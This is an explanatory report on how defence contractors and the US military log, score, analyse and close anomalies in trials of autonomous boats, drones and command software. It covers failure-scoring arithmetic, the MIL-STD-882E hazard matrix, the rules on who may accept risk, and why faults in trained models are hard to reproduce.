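# How defence contractors handle anomalies in trials of experimental military AI

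## Who tests experimental military AI, and what counts as an anomaly

Companies that build autonomous aircraft, boats and command software for armed forces test them for years, on ranges and at sea, before soldiers or sailors depend on them. The trials are meant to expose faults. In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a rival company's autonomous boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters story carried by TRT World.

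The boats were made by the US companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* judged from the stalled boat's appearance that it was Saronic's Corsair. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) reports US Central Command's confirmation that three Corsairs attacked a maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas a year after the collision. The Navy and both companies declined to comment on the collision, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, Saronic changed before the attack.

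### Anomaly, mishap and near miss

An anomaly is any behaviour in a test that the test plan or the design did not predict, whether or not it caused damage. A boat unexpectedly stopping in open water is an anomaly even if it then drifts harmlessly. A drone flying further than its designers calculated is also an anomaly, because it means they misunderstood something about how the drone works.

A mishap is an anomaly that injures someone or damages or destroys equipment. On 23 June 2025, a few weeks before the collision, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat out of a Californian harbour when the autonomous boat's engine started. The autonomous boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that, according to the Navy, the captain declined medical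 attention. The event was a mishap if the support boat was damaged, which seems likely, though the Navy did not say whether it was.

A near miss is an event that could have become a mishap but did not, because of luck or late intervention. Ryan Tseng, president of the drone company Shield AI, described one in *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank. It happened in 2024 during the war in Ukraine, not in a trial. The company's engineers expected jamming to cut off satellite navigation at about 200 feet, so they designed their V-BAT aircraft to rely on it up to that height. The aircraft lost the signal at about two feet. It flew some 60 kilometres in the wrong direction while people chased it, using a laptop to work out where it was. They found it circling and brought it down in a sunflower field. The company changed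 the software within 24 hours.

All three definitions apply to a particular test article, meaning one vehicle with one version of its software. The same airframe with new code is a different test article, and earlier good results may not carry over. Some newer command software is even harder to treat as a fixed test article. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent that keeps memories between sessions stops being the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody declares a change.

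### The companies, and the people in them

The older contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, Boeing, RTX and Northrop Grumman, mostly build to a government specification. The government pays for much of the development and tests the result against that specification. The venture-funded firms build first and sell afterwards. The best known of them is Anduril, founded in 2017. Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026) describes its "product-first model". Arena Magazine reports that Anduril's founders wanted to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf instead of waiting for contracts from the US Department of Defense. Anduril told Congress that it was "spending our own money".

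Much of that money comes from investors. Shield AI had raised over a billion dollars by mid-2025. Saronic reached a $4 billion valuation when federal records showed about $20 million or more from prototype agreements.

A firm that builds with its own money can run early trials before any customer has a contractual right to see the results, so its own staff may be the only people who know about the first anomalies. The two groups overlap, though. Anduril now holds large government contracts, and General Atomics, whose Predator drones have flown for over 30 years, is one of the older firms but is developing a new uncrewed fighter at closer to the newcomers' pace.

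At any of these companies, several teams deal with an anomaly, and each has different responsibilities. The division of work varies between firms, but the following is typical. Suppose a boat turns left during a run when it was supposed to go straight. The sea-test team (flight-test, for an aircraft) sees it first. Managers judge that team on safety and on how many planned runs it completes, so repeating a run sets it back. Vehicle engineers, who are responsible for the hull's speed, endurance and reliability, look for a sticking rudder. Software engineers check the logs to compare the sensor readings with the code's commands. They also have features to deliver in the next release, and a fault that appears only once takes a lot of work to trace.

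Safety and quality staff answer for injuries, for whether people followed procedures and for what the customer's inspectors find. The company's programme manager has to deliver to the customer on an agreed date at an agreed price. The manager usually also explains the left turn to the programme office, the government team that buys the system and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. Sales staff answer for orders, and they may have promised someone a demonstration with this boat next month.

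All of these people can honestly describe the same anomaly differently, as a rudder problem, a bug in an old release, a test run to repeat, or a two-day delay.

In California, the work was also divided among companies. Saronic and BlackSea built boats, and L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels in the Navy's programme. Autonomy software is the code, often including trained models, that lets a vehicle or command system perceive, decide or act without step-by-step human control. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the collision and the capsizing came from software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external software. Two others said that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract of nearly $20 million with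 L3Harris. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract and said it stood behind the safety of its product.

### Contractor, developmental and operational tests

A contractor test is a trial that a company runs on its own range or with its own staff, before or alongside government testing. For example, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, the company regularly flies the YFQ-42A, a fighter it is developing for the US Air Force, at its own facilities, and it began investigating the cause itself after one of the jets crashed in April 2026. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the main US rules for operational testing, government testers should observe contractor tests where useful and collect data from them. But the company normally holds the logs, and what the government can demand depends on the contract, so the instruction has the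 government's test team work out its access to contractor data early enough to shape the contract.

A developmental test is a trial during development to find faults and check the design against its specification. The term covers any test with this purpose, regardless of who runs it. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, includes tests by "the system developer, contractor, or government". A test that involves military operators can also be developmental. The Department of Defense (2023) wants developmental testing to include real operators carrying out whole missions in a controlled setting, so that problems between people and machine turn up early.

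An operational test has ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its purpose. A government test organisation runs the test. The contractor's employees may do only the jobs they would do once the system is deployed, such as maintenance, because a system that works with its designers present may not work for a tired crew without them. The programme manager sets up the wider test team at the start. Its listed members include users, safety officers and specialists in AI, autonomy and statistics, but not the contractor.

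Quicker buying routes have lighter operational tests. In the middle tier of acquisition, a US route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps, the test is a demonstration. If the system will go straight into service afterwards, testers must plan the demonstration as though it were the full initial test.

Labels in press releases are a poor guide to what kind of test took place. General Atomics described flights at its own facilities as part of an "operational test and evaluation program", although the aircraft was still in a phase for maturing the technology. The Navy called the June trial a "training activity", while DefenseScoop called it an experiment. In March 2026, the Pentagon was planning to revise its testing policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress.

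In government testing, the programme manager must keep a repository of test data, including notes on test conditions and any departure from the test plan. People with the right clearance and a need to know should have prompt access, even to proprietary and classified data. If required data is missing from an operational test, the test does not count as complete unless the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, waives the requirement. That office oversees operational testing for the Pentagon and reports to Congress.

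For programmes on its oversight list, the operational test office must also approve the test plan before testing starts and agree to later revisions. If the office's representatives can't be reached, the test lead may go ahead with a changed test event.

People on the range usually decide at the time whether to stop a trial for safety. Normally, anyone taking part can call a halt, and a test director or range safety officer decides when to resume. After the capsizing in June 2025, the Navy held an immediate safety stand-down. After the YFQ-42A crash, General Atomics announced a temporary pause in flights without saying who had ordered it. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) attributed the pause to the Air Force.

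A separate authority, usually outside the test organisation, decides whether a system enters service. Richard and colleagues distinguish this decision from testing, which produces data, and from evaluation, which judges the data against criteria. The authority also weighs need, cost and schedule, so it may field a system even when testers have thoroughly documented an anomaly.

### Software, hardware and procedure

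General Atomics attributes the YFQ-42A crash of 6 April 2026 to a software fault. The aircraft came down shortly after take-off and was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses both values to work out how hard to move the control surfaces, so an error there can make every correction too strong or too weak. The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble that the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvring and had made about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the standard one.

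This counts as autonomy software in the broad sense, since the code flies the aircraft without a pilot at the controls. But nothing in the company's account involves a trained model or a bad decision about a target, which is what most readers picture when they hear "AI failure". The Air Force took part in the review, which makes the finding somewhat more credible, but the public explanation comes from a firm competing for a production contract.

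In August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of another uncrewed jet, an Anduril fighter, before a planned Air Force test flight, according to the Wall Street Journal as relayed in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, a partisan piece in The Daily Wire defending the company, reports that the cause was apparently a nail, which someone found after a ground run. If that is right, the fault was in the hardware, but how the nail got there is a question about procedure.

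The capsized support boat is the best available example of a procedural or operator fault, though that classification is uncertain. The Navy's preliminary finding was that the towed boat received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. Either way, people were towing a boat whose engine could still start on command, and the Navy announced additional safety procedures as the remedy.

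Shield AI's stray aircraft doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. According to Tseng, its software worked as designed, but the assumption about where jamming would begin was wrong.

Press accounts often describe all of this as "AI failure", partly because reporters write in the first days, while investigators finish weeks or months later and may never publish their findings. Companies also sell these machines as AI-powered, so even a snapped bolt gets reported as an AI story. Later accounts can also present unconfirmed details as fact. In its account of the capsizing, The Maritime Executive said "a human participant" had sent the inadvertent command, which the Navy had not confirmed.

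Catalogues of AI incidents repeat the confusion. The AI Incident Database's entry for the capsizing lists "autonomous command-and-control software" among the allegedly implicated systems, based only on the article in which the Navy left the cause open. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, has a monitor that uses AI to write its labels. Its entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* covers drone crashes, a fire, losses to electronic jamming and boats that stopped responding, all labelled as malfunctions of AI systems because the vehicles are AI systems. The monitor distinguishes an "incident", where harm has occurred, from a "hazard", where it could occur, but it filed one copy of the same Reuters story as a hazard and another as an incident.

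### What the public can see

In September 2026, a LUCAS attack drone hit the water during a scheduled test on the Eglin range in Florida. Two days later, a charter fishing boat hauled in a drone resembling a LUCAS, missing its engine, propeller and nose cone. According to Military Times' *What a catch! Florida fishing boat reels in UAS resembling LUCAS drone* (2026), a base spokesperson said the military had recovered its aircraft but would neither confirm nor deny that it was the drone the boat had found. The article gives no cause for the crash.

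That is about the usual amount of information. Most anomaly records are company property or classified, and outsiders depend on five kinds of source, each with a slant of its own:

- Company statements come from the people who have the logs, and who also have a product to sell. They tend to appear once there is a fix to announce.
- Government audits are careful and mostly disinterested, but they usually examine programmes and policies, seldom a single flight, and they arrive late.
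- Official inquiries can get at the records, within limits that whoever commissioned them has set. Their reports may stay secret.
- Lawsuits can force documents into the open. Until a court rules, though, a complaint is one side's version.
- Journalism depends on leaks, and people who leak may have a grievance or work for a rival. It also favours crashes over uneventful afternoons.

A leaked official record can still be good evidence of what happened in a trial, even if the public doesn't know why it happened. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* relays a Reuters report, based on an Air Force test summary, that an Anduril Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground at Eglin in November 2025 and a second spiralled down soon afterwards.

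Anduril complained that such reporting serves to "elevate anomalies into cautionary tales", and said that the failures were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The complaint is self-interested, but the point about numbers is fair. It also weakens Anduril's complaint, because the company has the full count of tests and anomalies, and without that count outsiders can't work out a failure rate from the crashes that reach the news.

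## How a test anomaly is recorded, scored and closed

When an autonomous boat turns left instead of going straight, the only evidence at first is some data on its computer and the memories of the people watching. Fixing the fault requires a closed-loop failure reporting system, in which people log the failure, analyse it, correct it and check that the correction worked. US engineers call this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS).

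The US military's guide to running a failure reporting system is the Department of Defense's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995), a handbook covering hardware and its associated software. It is still current, since the department validated it in July 2019. Military handbooks are only guidance, but the department's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires defence acquisition programmes to keep such a system from design through testing and production and into service. In mid-2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no later version of the instruction.

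A company testing a boat with its own money, before any government programme exists, has no such duty, so its managers decide how carefully to record anomalies.

### From the range to the review board

Somebody, usually on the sea-test team, first has to notice the turn. Whoever saw it, often just one person, then decides whether to report it. A long turn in the wrong direction is hard to miss, but if the boat swerved for two seconds and then corrected itself, the observer may put it down to a wave. Errors are also harder to notice because much autonomy software can recover from them, so the boat still reaches its destination and the run looks like a success.

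Next, a test engineer writes a log entry. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, a failure report should identify the failed item, the symptoms, the test conditions, any readings from built-in tests and how long the item had been running. Somebody should then check the report for accuracy and submit it on a standard form.

That list works well for a pump but less well when a trained model steers the boat. The "failed item" may then be a model that the company retrained the night before, and its running time explains very little. A useful entry would also give the exact software and model version and what the sensors were detecting. For software problems, the handbook refers engineers to a separate standard, MIL-STD-1679, which dates from the 1970s. Many companies make a similar split, recording hardware faults in the quality department's database and software faults in the developers'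 issue tracker. An anomaly that could be either may end up in neither. An entry can also be too vague to use ("veered, reset, continued"), or somebody may change it later. An allegation not yet tested in court claims that this happened to some mishap reports.

The team also has to preserve the data before someone destroys it by accident. The test director normally gives the order, but the technicians on the dock carry it out, and they may not know that restarting the boat wipes part of its memory. Onboard computers can also overwrite raw video quickly because there is so much of it. If the system uses a trained model, the team needs to keep a copy of it as well as the sensor data. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's route for buying software. They found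 that the core guidance on tracing models and on when to retrain them was weak or missing, so a programme could follow it and still not know, a month after a trial, exactly which model had been steering the boat.

Containment means preventing further harm before anyone understands the fault. People might stop the trial, moor other boats that run the same software or switch off one function. People on the range can stop the day's run, but a longer pause is usually up to company management, the programme office or the military customer. Containment often goes wrong when nobody removes a workaround. For example, the crew learns to keep the boat away from other vessels, trials resume, and finding the cause no longer seems urgent.

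In failure analysis, engineers confirm that the failure was real and work out what happened inside the machine. An engineering manager decides how many people to assign, and a fault that appeared once may get one engineer for an afternoon. If that engineer can't make the boat turn left again, they may be tempted to close the report as "could not duplicate", even though the fault did occur. AI faults are particularly hard to reproduce.

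The root cause is whatever has to change to stop the failure from recurring. General Atomics has publicly attributed the YFQ-42A crash to a miscalculation by the autopilot, but has not explained how that error got through simulation and the earlier flights. A full root-cause analysis would explain this, and the company may have worked it out without publishing it. The lead engineer typically proposes the cause, and a review board accepts or rejects it. A failure may have more than one cause, and the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a causal factor as "one or several mechanisms" that trigger a hazard. Investigators can be tempted to stop at the first cause that is easy to fix or is somebody else's responsibility, such as "operator error", which is often both.

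Then someone has to choose a corrective action. Engineering managers usually make the choice, with the programme office's agreement if it affects the contract. MIL-STD-882E has an order of preference:

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe.
3. Add an engineered feature or device, such as an interlock, that interrupts the sequence leading to the mishap.
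4. Add a warning device.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Programmes should avoid relying on the fifth option alone if a mishap could fall into either of the two worst severity categories. After the capsizing in California, the Navy announced extra safety procedures, which belong to the fifth option, even though a boat that throws people into the sea could plainly kill someone. The Navy may also have changed the design without announcing it.

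Under the same standard, the programme must verify that the fix is in place and check that it works. The test team normally does this, preferably with someone who did not write the fix. The check is weak if the team repeats the run in calmer water, or only in simulation. The result is also hard to interpret if the new software contains thirty other changes, because any of them might have made the symptom disappear.

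Finally, a failure review board closes the report or sends it back. AIAA's *Performance-Based Failure Review Board (FRB) Requirements* (2009), a standard from the American professional society for aerospace engineers, describes a group of representatives from across the project who need enough authority to ensure that the root causes of all significant failures are found and corrected in good time. On small projects, one person may do the board's job. AIAA's 2019 edition says the project's lead reliability engineer commonly chairs the board, but leaves the structure open. The chair may therefore work for the manager whose delivery date depends on closing the report, and at a small company the engineer who wrote the fix could be the whole board. A board can also close a report because a fix is scheduled for the next release, and then nobody checks whether the release contained it.

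NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, can require an investigation from outside a programme. Its *Failure Review Board Policy* (2020) makes an investigation compulsory when the command's chief engineer directs one, though the chief engineer has to hear about the failure first.

### What counts as a failure

While engineers look for the cause, other people score the event by deciding whether it counts as a failure of the system and how severe it was. Programmes need scoring because a raw list of anomalies might include both a sunken boat and a flickering warning light.

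Scoring one more failure against a system can cost the contractor part of its fee and embarrass the government's own programme manager. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, programmes should draw up failure definitions and scoring criteria. For major systems, the contract has to describe how the parties will collect reliability data and use it to judge the contractor's performance. The Pentagon encourages fees and penalties tied to reliability in these contracts, and officials review progress towards the reliability target every quarter.

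The parties might define failure for the boat as straying more than 20 metres from its planned track for more than five seconds. They need to agree on the definition before the trial, because afterwards each of them will know which wording would have helped them.

Participants normally apply the definitions at a scoring conference, where they go through the incident reports one by one. The conference's name and membership vary between the armed services, but it usually includes representatives of the programme office, the users and the organisation that will evaluate the test. The company's engineers can explain what happened but generally don't vote, and for an operational test they generally stay out of the scoring altogether.

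The scoring conference first decides whether the event took place in a valid test. If it didn't, the conference scores it "no test". If it did, the conference decides how much the failure mattered to the mission, and then what to charge it to. A chargeable failure counts against the contractor's product. If a government-supplied radio cut out and caused a boat to stop, the builder would have a good case that the failure was not chargeable to the boat. A fair report to the sailors should still include the failure, because it stopped their boat.

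Operator error is the most disputed category. It is a reasonable score if a trained sailor ignored a clear instruction. It is much less reasonable if the "hold position" and "resume course" buttons look the same and are side by side, because the design helped cause the mistake. If several ordinary crews make the same mistake in an operational test, the mistake counts as a test finding.

These distinctions mean that the same system can have two valid reliability figures, which causes problems when somebody quotes one as if it were the other. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-785B* (1980), a reliability standard the department has since cancelled, separated basic reliability, which includes every failure within the item, from mission reliability, which is about whether the item completes its mission. Basic reliability is a better guide to how many mechanics and spare parts a unit will need.

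### Four hundred flight hours

In an invented example, a drone flies for 400 hours and fails 20 times, or once every 20 hours. The contract requires 45 hours between failures. At the scoring conference, the members score eight failures as "no test" and remove four more because the company has already fixed the fault behind them. That leaves eight failures in 400 hours, or one every 50 hours, so the drone passes without having flown again.

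| How the conference counts | Failures | Hours | Hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Without the eight "no test" failures | 12 | 400 | 33 |
| Also without the four "already fixed" failures | 8 | 400 | 50 |
| As above, but also without 80 hours of invalid flying | 8 | 320 | 40 |

A "no test" score is legitimate when the conditions were outside what the test plan allowed, for example if someone at the range left a jammer on by mistake or technicians fitted a temporary part that no customer would receive. Difficult conditions are not enough to justify it. If a drone has to work in rain and under jamming, failures in those conditions count.

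A simple check for bias is to ask whether the conference would also have excluded a successful flight in the same conditions. If the jammer made a day's flying invalid, all of that day's hours are invalid, including those when nothing went wrong. In the last row of the table, the invalid conditions covered 80 hours. Removing those hours along with the failures gives one failure every 40 hours, which means the drone misses the requirement. Dropping the failures but keeping the hours is the easiest way to inflate the figure, and it can happen through carelessness as easily as through dishonesty.

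"Already fixed" is legitimate if the fix is in the aircraft, someone has verified it and the drone has since flown long enough for the fault to have come back. The flying time needed depends on how often the fault used to appear. Suppose all four failures happened in the first 100 hours, and the company then installed the fix and flew the other 300 without a repeat. At the old rate, you would expect 12 more failures in those 300 hours. If failures happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻¹², or about six in a million, so the fix almost certainly had an effect.

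Now suppose the four failures were spread over the first 375 hours, and the system ran with the fix for only the last 25. If the fix did nothing, you would expect about 0.27 failures in those 25 hours, and the chance of seeing none would be about 77%. Removing the four failures from the count would then rest almost entirely on the company's claim that the fix worked.

A fix also creates a new test article. The cleanest method is to restart the count with the new version, though this needs flying hours the programme may not have. Frequent early failures can be a good sign if the programme keeps fixing their causes, which is the idea behind reliability growth, but they still belong in the record.

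Even if every exclusion is right, eight failures aren't many to judge by. On the same assumption of a steady rate, a drone with a true average of one failure every 31 hours would have eight or fewer in 400 hours about one time in ten. A careful scoring report would state that uncertainty and list the original 20 failures, with the reason for removing each of the 12, so that a reader who disagrees about the jammer could recalculate the figure.

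### The hazard matrix

Hours per failure is a poor measure of danger, because a boat that rarely fails might still ram a crewed vessel when it does. US programmes judge danger using MIL-STD-882E, which defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap. No mishap has to have happened, so an unexpected left turn that harms nobody in open water is still evidence of a hazard, and the safety engineers have to rate what the same turn could do in a busy harbour.

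Contractors first rate an anomaly for severity. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal one could cause an injury or illness that leads to at least one lost working day, or cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Anything less is negligible. The scale has equivalent levels for environmental damage.

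Because of the money thresholds, the same bug can receive very different severity ratings in different uncrewed systems. If it crashes a $20 million jet in an empty desert, the accident is rated catastrophic, but the same crash with a $200,000 drone is rated marginal. The drone's makers may therefore face much less scrutiny for the bug, unless someone points out that another crash could hit someone.

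Engineers then rate the probability, from frequent down to improbable, and read the risk level off a grid:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

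There is also a level called "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings can never get a hazard to that level.

The Department of Defense prefers numbers to verbal ratings where suitable data exist, and "improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. Testing an experimental system can't come close to demonstrating a probability that low. After 43 flights without a crash, roughly the number the YFQ-42A's new autopilot had made, the crash rate could still be as high as 7% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level. The lowest probability ratings therefore depend mostly on engineering judgement, and engineers may disagree.

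Version E of MIL-STD-882 dates from 2012 and is still in force. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing, reported that Change 1, an amendment to cover civilian harm, came out in September 2023, and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend either revising the standard as version F or adopting a civilian standard instead. As of June 2026, a standards catalogue still listed the amended version E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the latest version. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, also cites version E.

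### Software, by degree of control

Software doesn't wear out like a bearing, and past data are a poor guide to how often new code will fail. So MIL-STD-882E has a second grid for software, with degree of control in place of probability. There are five categories:

- Autonomous software controls hardware that could cause a mishap, and nobody can detect an error and step in before it's too late.
- Semi-autonomous software has similar control, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism or a person to step in.
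- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that need something or someone else to complete them, with enough independent safeguards.
- Influential software supplies information that people use to make decisions, but doesn't need an operator to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- The last category is for software with no effect on safety.

Combining this category with severity gives an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2, they can skip the code analysis. If they don't complete the required checks, the shortfall itself becomes a risk, rated high for index 1 and serious for index 2.

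Suppose the boat's collision-avoidance software could cause a critical mishap. If it steers with nobody able to intervene in time, it counts as autonomous and gets index 1. If the company argues that a remote operator would have time to take over, it counts as semi-autonomous and gets index 2. That argument may be fair, but it depends on how quickly a tired operator with a delayed video feed can react. The company should measure that reaction time before anyone skips the code analysis that index 1 requires.

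Code analysis also suits trained models poorly, because their behaviour comes mostly from numbers set in training rather than from code an engineer can read. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of them from the Pentagon's AI office, warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that safety methods developed for conventional software may be insufficient for AI. They also note that separate safety and security reviews can both miss the same hazard. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a manipulated sensor input could make it move dangerously, while the security testers look only for familiar software vulnerabilities. Their framework keeps MIL-STD-882E's definition of risk but broadens "mishap" to include harm to society and to the mission.

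### Who may accept the risk

Programmes can rarely remove every hazard, so somebody has to accept the remaining risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. A briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association, dates this rule to March 2007. The rule applies to tests as well as to service use. For a test, the programme assesses the risk of one combination of hardware and software during that event, so a new software version may need a new assessment.

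Under the Department of Defense's instruction, the level of a risk determines which official decides on it. The component acquisition executive, the top buying official of an armed service, decides on high risks, though the Pentagon's own acquisition executive can also do so. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, decides on serious risks, and the programme manager decides on medium and low ones.

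For high and serious risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. In a test, that person comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk, and has a rank comparable to the deciding official's.

The Air Force (2026) has redesignated its programme executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives, who presumably inherit the authority over serious risks. Under the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, these executives can move money and quickly adjust a system's features to deliver on time and under budget. The person who accepts a serious safety risk may therefore also be accountable for the delay that fixing it would cause.

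Lowering a risk's severity or probability by one category can move the decision to accept it to someone more junior. Suppose the boat's unexplained turn could kill somebody, and the safety engineers rate the probability of another such turn as occasional. The risk is high, and the decision goes to the service's top buying official. If the engineers change "occasional" to "remote", the risk becomes serious and the decision goes to the programme executive officer. If someone then argues that a boat of this size would injure people but not kill them, the severity drops from catastrophic to critical and the risk becomes medium. The programme manager, who is also responsible for keeping the programme on schedule, can then accept the risk without the users' formal agreement.

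Each of these changes could be correct. The engineers may have found and fixed the cause, or the range may have moved all crewed vessels out of the area, which would justify a lower rating for that test. A lower rating is suspicious when nothing about the boat, the range or the evidence has changed.

Where a contract requires MIL-STD-882E, the programme has to keep a tracking system that lists each hazard's original risk rating, later ratings, the fixes, the proof that they worked and every acceptance decision. Both the company and the government have access to the system, and the government receives rights to its data, which it can't count on for a company's ordinary test logs. If the boat's rating fell from high to medium in the month before a demonstration, an inspector could look up what new evidence the engineers had.

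## Why AI faults are hard to reproduce and trace

Engineers usually trace a fault by making it happen again. If a pump leaks, they run it on a bench until it leaks, then change one part at a time until it stops. This only works if the same conditions reliably produce the fault. With trained models and AI agents, a fault may come back once in fifty tries, or only in conditions that nobody recorded, or not at all because the software has changed. A company can therefore investigate honestly and still close the report without having fixed the fault.

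### Thirty clean runs

Suppose a fault makes an autonomous boat turn left instead of going straight in 2% of its runs. This has happened once, and the engineers want to see it again with better recording equipment on board. If the runs are independent, the chance of n normal runs in a row is 0.98ⁿ, so the engineers would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the turn again. At half an hour per run, that would take about 75 hours.

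Few managers would pay for that. More likely, an engineer changes a setting that looks suspicious, the team does 30 runs, and the boat goes straight every time. Even if the change did nothing, this would happen about 55% of the time, given a 2% chance of the fault in each run (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

The 30 clean runs let the team exclude fault rates above about 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a rate of 9.5% would produce 30 clean runs only 5% of the time. The team still can't exclude the 2% rate it started with.

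| True fault rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once | Chance of 30 clean runs if nothing was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 21% |
| 2% | 149 | 55% |
| 1% | 299 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97% |

In practice, nobody knows which row applies. If the boat turned left once in its first 50 runs, the best estimate of how often it does so is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval goes from about one run in 2,000 to one in nine.

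Clean runs are evidence that a fix worked. If a fault appeared in 2% of runs before the fix, an engineer who gave the fix a 50% chance of being right should raise that to about 65% after 30 clean runs, and to about 95% after 149. But a report marked "could not reproduce, closed" doesn't show how many runs were done. If a company handled 20 such faults with 30 runs each, and none of its fixes worked, it would close about 11 of them by mistake, even if everyone reported the results honestly. A more accurate entry would be "not seen in 30 runs, rates below 9.5% not excluded", and the report would stay open.

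Partial fixes are even harder to confirm. Retraining a model may make a fault rarer without removing it. The team would need roughly 2,300 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% fault rate from a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level.

Sailing a boat 4,600 times to check one fault is impractical, so companies use simulators, which can do thousands of runs overnight. But a simulator contains only the conditions that someone put into it. If salt on the camera lens caused the turn and the simulated lens is always clean, even a million simulated runs won't reproduce it.

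The runs at sea may also be less independent than the arithmetic requires. Thirty runs on one calm morning share the same light, crew and boat, so together they may provide little more evidence than one careful observation of how the boat behaves on calm mornings.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

A fault that appears in 2% of runs may depend on a specific condition. Suppose the boat turns left half the time when low sun reflects off another vessel's wake, and that reflection occurs in 4% of runs, giving an overall fault rate of 2%. An engineer who knows about the reflection can go out at sunset, have a launch cross ahead of the boat and have a 97% chance of seeing the fault within five runs. Without that knowledge, the engineer could do every run in the morning and never see the fault, no matter how many runs the budget allows.

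One line in the log about the sun could save more than a hundred runs, but nobody on the range had a reason to write it down. An engineer can list the few values that conventional steering code uses, such as speed, heading and position, whereas a vision model uses every pixel in the picture. Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes in the input to such models can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how they will behave. Sensor wear and material fatigue can also gradually change the behaviour of an AI-enabled system, so the camera that recorded the fault in spring may produce a slightly different picture by autumn.

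Finding the condition doesn't fully explain the fault either. The log may record that the model reported an obstacle to starboard where there was only water, but it usually won't record why. Kapusta and colleagues list this opacity as a barrier to diagnosing failures.

Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, for instance when two messages arrive in an unusual order. Engineers can read the code to look for the place where the order matters, but a fault in a trained model may have no such place to find.

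One of the better remedies is replay, in which the team records everything that reaches the boat's computer during a run and feeds it back in on a bench. Many vision models give the same or nearly the same output when they get identical input on the same hardware. If the left turn reappears on the bench, the engineers can reproduce the 2% fault whenever they like, and they can mask the reflection or swap the model to see what stops it.

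Replay stops being reliable once the changed software steers differently. The recording shows the view from a boat that was turning left, and a boat that had gone straight would have had a different view a second later. Engineers can use the recording to show that the new version avoids the original mistake, but not that it would have finished the run safely. Richard and colleagues have a similar reservation about replaying AI agents, because replay reproduces only the recorded interactions and not the full behaviour of the system in service.

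### Updates in the middle of an investigation

Faults are also harder to trace when companies update their software every week or two. By the time an engineer is free to look at the left turn, every boat in the harbour may be running a newer version. If the newer version completes 30 runs without the fault, the update may have removed it by accident, made it rarer, or had no effect on it. It is sensible to reproduce the fault on the old version before trying the new one. Teams are tempted to skip the first step because it means putting old software back on a boat that somebody needs for next week's demonstration.

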